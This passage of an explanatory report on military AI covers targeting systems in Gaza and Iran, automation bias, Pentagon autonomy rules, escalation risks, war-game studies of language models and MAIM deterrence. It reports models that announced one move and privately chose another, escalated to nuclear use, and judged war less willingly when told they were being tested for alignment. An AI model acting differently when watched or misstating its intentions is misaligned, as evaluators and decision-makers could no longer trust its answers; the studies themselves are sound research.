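The best-known reports of such lists come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

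According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wide use of the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent were correct. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. People known to have been wrongly listed included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who had been given a militant's old phone.

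If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 people who were not militants. The real number could be higher or lower. One source said that the length of the list kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative, and a sample drawn under one definition is little evidence of accuracy under a looser one.

The Israeli army denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers may attack. Its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful to attack.

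A recorded lecture from 2023 is hard to reconcile with part of that statement. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool that starts from known Hamas members and finds other people who resemble them. The officer said the army had used the tool in Gaza in 2021, but that people made the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the army has had software for finding suspected militants. It doesn't confirm the 20-second checks, for which the evidence is the accounts of anonymous officers. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected could settle that question, but the army has not published any.

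The Israeli army is more open about the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-assisted targeting unit produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. The army says the Gospel only makes recommendations, which an analyst then checks. Unless the army also employed many more analysts, they must have given each target much less attention.

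### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System covers more of the targeting process than either Israeli system appears to. A commander can use one screen to see a threat, the weapons within reach and several options for attacking it, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Claude lets users question the system in ordinary language.

Maven and Claude ranked targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and helped to assess the results of strikes, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting. Using the same system for both targeting and assessment carries a risk, because a building that Maven's data wrongly describes as a barracks could be recorded as a destroyed barracks.

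American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Many teams work at once, and planners had chosen some targets before the war began, so dividing such numbers by the time available doesn't show that nobody can have checked the targets properly, as some writers conclude. The small number of people Maven needs is more worrying. In earlier exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*. That leaves far fewer people to catch mistakes, even if the software makes fewer than those 2,000 people did.

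Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may be unable to keep up. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

The worst known error of the war is the strike on a girls' school in Minab. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit it, reportedly because planners used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The strike killed more than 165 people, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but publicly available satellite images showed it had been separate from the base since about 2017.

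It isn't publicly known whether Maven or Claude put the school on a target list. A planner using a paper map and the same old record could make the same mistake, but faster planning leaves less time for someone to look at a recent picture. AI could also help prevent such mistakes. NDTV reports that targeting experts have suggested automatically checking each target against public sources such as Google Maps and passing anything odd to a person. Such a check might have saved the school, and it would add little delay to most strikes.

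### Do people correct the machine?

Targeting decisions can suffer from what psychologists call "automation bias", people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when they should question it. They can also suffer from the opposite mistake, "algorithm aversion", which is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and the researcher Lauren Kahn tested whether people rely too much or too little on AI advice. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones and then identified more aircraft. Some received suggestions they were told came from an AI system, while others were told the suggestions came from a human analyst, and they could change their answers. Horowitz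 and Kahn also described the adviser as highly competent to some participants but not to others.

Participants who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants also relied more on help when the task was harder or when they believed the adviser was competent. A short course on a new targeting tool could therefore make soldiers worse at questioning the tool if it gives them confidence without teaching them how the tool fails. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their decisions.

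Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make the stakes feel more real by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage left by a drone strike. They also asked participants to take the simulation seriously. Participants saw a quick series of images labelled as enemies or allies, then had to remember how one of them had been labelled and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them. Its advice was random, but participants reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

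This is strong evidence that people under time pressure defer to machine advice that is stated confidently. It probably overstates the problem for trained analysts, who can look at an image again and may know how often their software fails. But training doesn't remove the problem. In 2003 American crews of the Patriot air defence system shot down a British aircraft that the system had misclassified as an enemy missile, and an American aircraft after the system reported a false missile track. Three airmen were killed. A Pentagon review found that the crews had been trained to trust the software.

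The order in which people review the evidence and an AI system's advice seems to matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice harmed participants' judgments more when they saw it before forming their own opinion. A targeting team could therefore have an analyst assess the raw evidence before seeing the system's score. Doing this for every target would lose much of the time the system saves, but a team could do it for a random sample and for any target near civilians.

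### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on human control is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current public text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

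The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. A commander could exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon and what it may attack, and then let it select among the targets it finds. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. Operators need training, controls they can understand and a clear way to switch functions off.

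A drone that attacks a particular column of tanks chosen by its operator is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because under the directive a general type of target isn't a "specific target group".

Most new autonomous weapons need approval twice, once before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They have to confirm that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that it allows enough human judgement and that testing is adequate. A substantial change to the algorithm or the intended targets requires a new review.

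Semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of defence, such as a supervised gun that shoots at missiles approaching a crewed ship, are exempt from the reviews. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers and the unclear terms. According to AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, legislators have drafted a rule that would require the secretary to explain any waiver to Congress within 30 days.

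The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although many people think it does. Horowitz, who was in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A Pentagon official added to the confusion in June 2026 by telling NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how American forces operate, but the directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons.

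Outsiders can't tell how strict the Pentagon's weapon reviews are. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through one, according to Lawfare. The Pentagon would say little when DefenseScoop (2023) asked how it was carrying out the revised process.

The directive has a larger gap for systems like Maven, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that recommends targets to a person, who then orders a strike with an ordinary missile, probably falls outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That change is sensible, at least for the testing rules, because a wrong coordinate is just as deadly whether it guides an autonomous drone or a missile fired by a person.

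The Senate's draft defence policy act would partly close the gap by barring the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". But NOTUS points out that the draft doesn't explain what that judgement would involve.

### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, Memorandum 11 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. As of 5 December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, has changed. It may have issued one privately, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine in April. Under the defence policy act for 2024, it must tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, but the act doesn't require it to tell the public.

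In May Emil Michael told senators that the rules should recognise "different risk levels", according to The Cipher Brief. Michael's examples were machines that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile after launch. These are good arguments for flexibility, since no person could approve each shot in time and the targets are objects, but they don't justify looser rules for attacks on people in towns.

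The targeting doctrine goes further. It describes an expected move from current practice, in which people initiate actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". NDTV reports that it also says commanders remain responsible. A person who only monitors has to notice a mistake and stop it in time, which is harder than refusing to approve it. The experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect people to do this well.

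### Who tests the systems

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The director sets standards for testing autonomous weapons, approves the test plans for major programmes and helps decide when a changed system needs new tests.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require, and he expected the changes to save about $300 million a year. The armed services still test their own systems, but the cut weakened the check that is independent of the people who want a system to pass.

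AI needs more testing than most equipment because a new version of a language model can behave differently on tasks that the old one handled well, whereas a tank's gun stays much the same for years. The 30-day deadline for new models in Hegseth's January strategy leaves little time to repeat a serious test.

The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 survey provides limited evidence of what testers might find. Officials on six of the ten AI projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations, according to KJZZ. This is partly reassuring, because it means those teams were looking for risks. The responsible-AI staff who could help such teams work in a separate office, which told the auditors it was unlikely to fill its vacancies while being restructured, according to Military Times.

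The Pentagon is shortening other checks too. A September 2026 memo requires lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and bars the services from repeating a safety review unless something important has changed (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). These limits are reasonable for weapons that shoot at drones, but it would be much riskier to use them as a model for software that helps choose human targets.

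### Does AI reduce harm to civilians?

There is no good public evidence so far that AI has made strikes safer for civilians, but the hope that it will has some basis. According to the revised doctrine, for example, AI will check information from several sensors against each other, which could well save lives.

The most detailed search for such evidence concerns Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years before and after.

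| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules on strikes there. That change could explain both the extra strikes and the higher rate, and nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. The figures therefore don't show that AI caused the deaths, but they are evidence against any claim that its arrival made the campaign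 as a whole safer for civilians.

AI could also make each strike safer and still lead to more deaths. If it cut deaths per strike by a third but doubled the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by a third. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. If he is right, fewer mistakes per strike would not reliably mean less harm to civilians.

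The Pentagon does publish some information about civilian deaths. In a report to Congress that became public in August 2026, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But it rarely discloses whether a particular strike used AI. To compare strikes with and without AI, researchers would need to know:

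- what the system recommended, and what evidence it used
- how long people spent reviewing each recommendation, and how many they rejected
- how accurate the system was for that type of target and terrain
- what an independent investigation later found at the site.

The military probably already has many records of what users see and approve, because software like Maven can log both. Auditors with security clearances could study those logs without publishing any targets. A very low rejection rate could mean that reviewers were approving targets carelessly or that the recommendations were good. To find out which, the auditors could add known errors to an exercise and count how many the reviewers caught.

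## Whether military AI makes war or escalation more likely

A targeting error usually kills people at one site, but during a crisis between two nuclear-armed states it could start or widen a war. No known war has begun because of military AI, so the evidence comes from older automated systems, drone incidents, war games and theory. Much of the debate is about strategic stability, which means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or escalate in a crisis.

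### Less time to decide

Software that finds targets and plans strikes faster leaves the other side less time to react. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes of an attack has no time to wait for a second report or call the rival government, so it may give commanders or machines advance permission to respond.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 shows why even a few minutes for human judgement can matter. Sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a new satellite system to report that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to decide quickly what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

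Petrov's superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him, so he may not have prevented a nuclear war by himself. But he relied on a general idea of how such a war would start, which nobody had programmed into the system, and he needed time to apply it.

Speed can also give leaders more time to think, for example when software assembles in seconds a picture of events that used to take staff ten minutes. Whether leaders can use that time depends mostly on their forces. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait, while one whose missiles sit in known silos may feel that it has to act sooner. In a 2020 RAND war game about a crisis in East Asia, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game shows that this can happen to experienced people, but not how often it would.

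### Misread signals and accidents

Governments in a crisis judge each other partly by what their forces do. When a pilot turns back or a captain holds fire after a collision, the other side can usually guess why. A drone boat that crosses a boundary might be following orders, applying a badly written rule or reacting to jamming, and the other side can't easily tell which.

Two automated systems could also provoke each other. One side's software might classify a radar switching on as preparation for an attack and move aircraft in response. The other side's software might then classify that movement as an attack. Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent before they recovered most of the loss within the hour. An exchange can halt trading when this happens, but nobody has similar authority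 over two opposing armed forces.

Accidents are most dangerous between countries that already distrust each other. When American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, the British government did not suspect a deliberate attack. If one of the aircraft had been Russian or Chinese, its government would have had to guess whether the Americans meant to do it.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of accident in a war game with 214 human experts from military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds. They worked in 48 teams, each advising an American president during a confrontation near Taiwan. Each team first recommended how to use a new AI weapon. Regardless of the recommendation, the president then used the weapon, and it misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia.

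What teams were told about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training made no measurable difference to their recommendations. Their response to the accident did depend on whether China then tried to escalate or to keep things as they were. With only 48 teams, the game could have missed small effects. Still, experts paid discouragingly little attention to whether the weapon worked, and the results suggest that what governments do in the hours after an accident may matter more than the accident itself.

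### Cheaper force and cheaper losses

Opponents of autonomous weapons fear that leaders will use force more readily when they can send machines instead of soldiers. But a country that loses only a machine has less reason to retaliate.

In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea, causing it to crash, and the United States protested but did not retaliate. By contrast, after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor in December 2019, the United States bombed the militia it blamed and, within about a week of the attack, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

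These cases differ in many ways besides whether an American died. Drone incidents also sometimes escalate. In February 2018 an Iranian drone flew into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down and bombed the drone's control station in Syria. Syrian air defences then brought down an Israeli jet, and Israel responded with a much larger round of strikes.

War games allow a fairer comparison because the organiser can change one detail and keep the rest the same. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran games with security professionals in which an opponent shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone, and players retaliated less for the drone. He argues that drones make leaders more willing to launch risky missions and less likely to escalate when one goes wrong. That would mean more incidents but milder ones, and not necessarily fewer wars, since any of those incidents could still kill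 somebody.

### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after an attack. Countries protect it by hiding missiles on submarines and on launchers that move by road. AI could help an enemy find them by searching satellite images and sonar recordings for signs that people miss.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a standard model to show why this matters. A state considering a first strike weighs what it would gain if it destroyed all the rival's weapons against the cost of striking and the damage it would suffer if some weapons survived. The smallest gain that would justify a strike is:

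- (cost of striking + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success.

Suppose striking costs 10 units and retaliation would do 100 units of damage.

| Chance of destroying all the rival's weapons | Gain needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 120 |
| 90% | 22 |

Better detection could therefore make a first strike far more tempting even if nuclear war remained just as destructive. The formula assumes that a state loses nothing by waiting, but a government that expected to be attacked would strike first for a smaller gain.

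In practice, a successful first strike is very hard. If an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each submarine, it would find a whole fleet of four 66 per cent of the time and a whole fleet of ten only 35 per cent of the time. It would also have to destroy the submarines almost simultaneously. The Chinese military has asked for ways to detect American submarines, but no public evidence suggests that anyone is close to having this ability. Road-mobile launchers are probably easier to find, especially in a small country. The side that is hiding can use AI too, for instance to plan routes and place decoys.

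Long before detection works, a government that fears its missiles could be found may move them more often, keep more of them ready to fire or let local commanders launch them. Each of these steps makes an accident more likely. The security dilemma is most harmful here. A navy may want better submarine detection only to protect its own ships, but its rival has to consider that the same system could be used to prepare a first strike.

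### Better warning and verification

AI could also make governments less likely to attack by mistake. With software that compares satellite, radar and seismic data, Petrov might have learned sooner that no missiles were coming. Even in ordinary intelligence work, AI could calm a crisis if it showed that a rival's troops really were on an exercise.

AI is less reliable at judging what other governments intend. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested language models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, giving them only the information available at each moment. The models generally reasoned more reliably about economic and logistical questions than about ambiguous political questions involving many parties. They first expected the conflict to be contained quickly and only later described a wider escalation. A government that relied on them in the first days might have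 prepared for too small a war.

AI could help states verify arms agreements by counting launchers in satellite images or flagging unusual activity at a factory for inspectors. That would make it safer to accept limits, because cheating would be harder to hide. But software that can count a country's launchers can often also locate them, so states may prefer to share agreed data about fixed sites and keep mobile weapons out of view.

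### AI in nuclear warning and command

Before a country can fire a nuclear weapon in response to an attack, satellites and radars have to detect the attack, and staff have to decide whether the signal is real. Advisers then give the leader options, the leader chooses, and a communications network carries the order to the forces. AI could do some of the work at every stage. Even a leader who makes the final decision without a machine depends on earlier work by machines and staff.

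Detecting a nuclear attack is hard for AI because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system checks for an attack once a minute and wrongly reports one in every million checks on average. It would make 525,600 checks a year and raise a false alarm about every two years. No country has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear-armed state, so every alarm so far would have been false. Engineers also have no data from real attacks to train or test the software, so they must use simulations, which may leave out unusual events such as a strange reflection off a cloud.

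On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States had not said this together before. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made some commitment of this kind.

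The Lima statement is a political promise that provides for no inspections and does not define "human control". It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, which no government has publicly proposed to give to a machine. It does not rule out AI in warning systems or in software that recommends a response, so giving a president four minutes to accept or reject a machine's recommendation would technically comply with it.

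Some governments may also want more automation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which Payne (2026) cites in *AI Arms and Influence*, suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. That gives a weak or frightened government a reason to automate retaliation and to tell its enemies about it.

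The promise is still worth having. It gives officials in both countries grounds to object if someone proposes an automatic launch system, and neither side has to give up anything it currently wants. But it offers much less protection at the earlier stages, where AI is more likely to be used.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which one model ran all eight invented countries in each simulation. Over 14 turns, the model chose each country's moves from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The experiment covered five models and three opening scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

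All five models escalated at first, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and all tended to build up their countries' forces. Of the four models with safety training, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose nuclear attacks, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose them in at most about 0.2 per cent of actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 per cent of the time.

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate the teams in their Taiwan game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did, but the newer GPT-4o matched them on only nine. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' choices. These models are now obsolete, and the two studies are mainly useful for comparison with later ones.

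Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test in 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The game sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told it was an accident.

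The table gives the share of each model's games in which its side reached each level. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
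| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The university's summary, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, understates this result by describing the figure as the share of scenarios with nuclear threats. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so their storylines may explain part of the difference. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars were accidents in which the game escalated actions that were already extreme. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

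In the simulated wars, nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after moves at any nuclear level, including threats, and 18 per cent of the time once a side had used tactical weapons. The Axios article *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives the 25 per cent figure as the rate after nuclear use alone.

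These games probably encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, and GPT-5.2 held back in its open-ended games against other models and lost them all. Some scenarios included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again. A model that has learned from strategy books and war games could take these conditions as an instruction to win a game, with no need to weigh the deaths as a real leader would.

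Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models in a format with no winner. They gave the models 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, varied the countries and wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent.

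The two results are closer than they look, because a small risk on each decision adds up to a large one over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, and both players chose on each turn, making about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 47 per cent of the games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the deadlines, the rivalry and the rewards for winning.

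The models' inconsistency may be the more important result for a military user, because a staff officer who asks a model once cannot know whether a second try would produce the opposite advice. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Across all the models, 31 per cent of answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it advised the United States. This gap could partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

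Models may also behave better in tests than in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Willingness fell in all 20 models. In most of them, the chance of success had the largest effect on the original answers. With the added sentence, civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12 models, mainly because the chance of success and public support counted for less.

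None of these experiments shows that a real crisis with AI advisers would end in nuclear war. Armed forces are much more likely to use a language model to summarise intelligence, predict what a rival will do or draft a list of options than to let it decide on a launch, so the forecasts in Payne's games are closer to real use than the launches. The models usually predicted their opponents fairly well, but they failed badly when GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour near a deadline. In two games, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's history of empty threats and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear strike, just before GPT-5.2 launched one.

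A human analyst could make the same mistake, but a model's mistake could be harder to correct because people tend to trust machines. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody yet has a method for verifying that an advanced model won't make decisions that escalate catastrophically. Until such a method exists, it would be sensible to test models on long crises as well as single questions, repeat each test many times and avoid telling the model it is being tested. Researchers also need to study officers working with the models, since the officers would make the decisions.

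### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think the most dangerous moment would come while a country was still building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the great powers would sabotage any rival that seemed close to succeeding, and that if every government expects this, none will dare to race. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

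Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the premises:

- A state with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, and perhaps escape nuclear retaliation.
- A small lead could suddenly become a huge one through "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help.
- Rivals couldn't trust a promise to use the technology peacefully, and they would also be in danger if its makers lost control of it.
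- Rivals can sabotage the work, because large data centres are hard to hide or bury, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

Sabotage could begin with a cyber attack that spoils a training run and end with missiles hitting a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss in advance what would trigger each step, allow some inspection of their data centres and avoid defences so strong that a rival would see them as an escalation.

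Critics doubt that the threat is credible. Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's AI projects have many weak points. Their reply is fair if the goal is to delay a project by months, but less convincing if the goal is to stop it, since a great power can repair a data centre and restart the training.

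A government would also have to know when to act. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably, because training runs look much alike from outside and the important advance might be an idea in a researcher's notebook. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that inspections would improve the information. They also think threats can work without setting exact limits, as American threats to retaliate for a cyber attack on the power grid seem to.

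But intelligence recursion might not be obvious to rivals, unlike an attack on a power grid, which is obvious once the lights go out. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns about superintelligence, fears that recursion could be over within days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years.

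Rehman and colleagues raise what may be the hardest problem for the theory. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still force the state to spend money on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. This would slow a race, but it is a much weaker result than the theory's name suggests.

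The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails because MAIM rewards striking first. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because neither side can disarm the other, so neither gains by attacking early. Under MAIM, a government has to attack before its rival succeeds, and waiting too long could be fatal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly argues that the loser of a race to superintelligence would have no second strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, which makes the precedent discouraging, although the war had other causes too.

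Better security for AI models could make escalation more likely. Companies have good reasons to protect their models from thieves and hackers, but the same protection would block the milder kinds of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence, warns that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if missile strikes were the only threat left.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, rather than in a sudden leap, so no single moment would justify a war. If he is right, MAIM would risk war to prevent something that was never going to happen. Hendrycks and Khoja had already responded to other critics who doubted that one country could pull far ahead, arguing that most of the leading AI companies are planning for AI that speeds up its own development. Governments can't be sure which side is right, and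 a government that believed in a sudden leap might attack even if it was wrong. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping the peace.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up with each other's progress and make their societies more resilient to AI-related attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first, and argues that the United States should be able to avoid disaster however the technology develops. Much of this would be useful even without a race. For example, a power grid that can survive an AI-assisted cyber attack can also survive an ordinary one.

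Promises of restraint are hard to make credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their existence even if it had AI powerful enough to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja think such promises would not reassure Russia. Mazarr concedes that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but sees them as a base for further measures that each side could verify.

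## Whether international agreements can limit military AI

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they decided to spend two more years drawing up an agreement, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. No treaty yet deals specifically with military AI, and the European Union's AI Act exempts it. The existing laws of war apply to military AI, and even governments that oppose new rules accept this.

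### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members add a protocol for each kind of weapon, and existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Campaigners want a new protocol for autonomous weapons.

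The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using this rule to prevent treaty negotiations. The previous review conference, in 2021, failed after Russian and American opposition, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*.

In 2023 the members got around the dispute by asking a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". Governments that wanted a treaty could then work on the same text as governments that wanted only guidelines. The experts adopted their text on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

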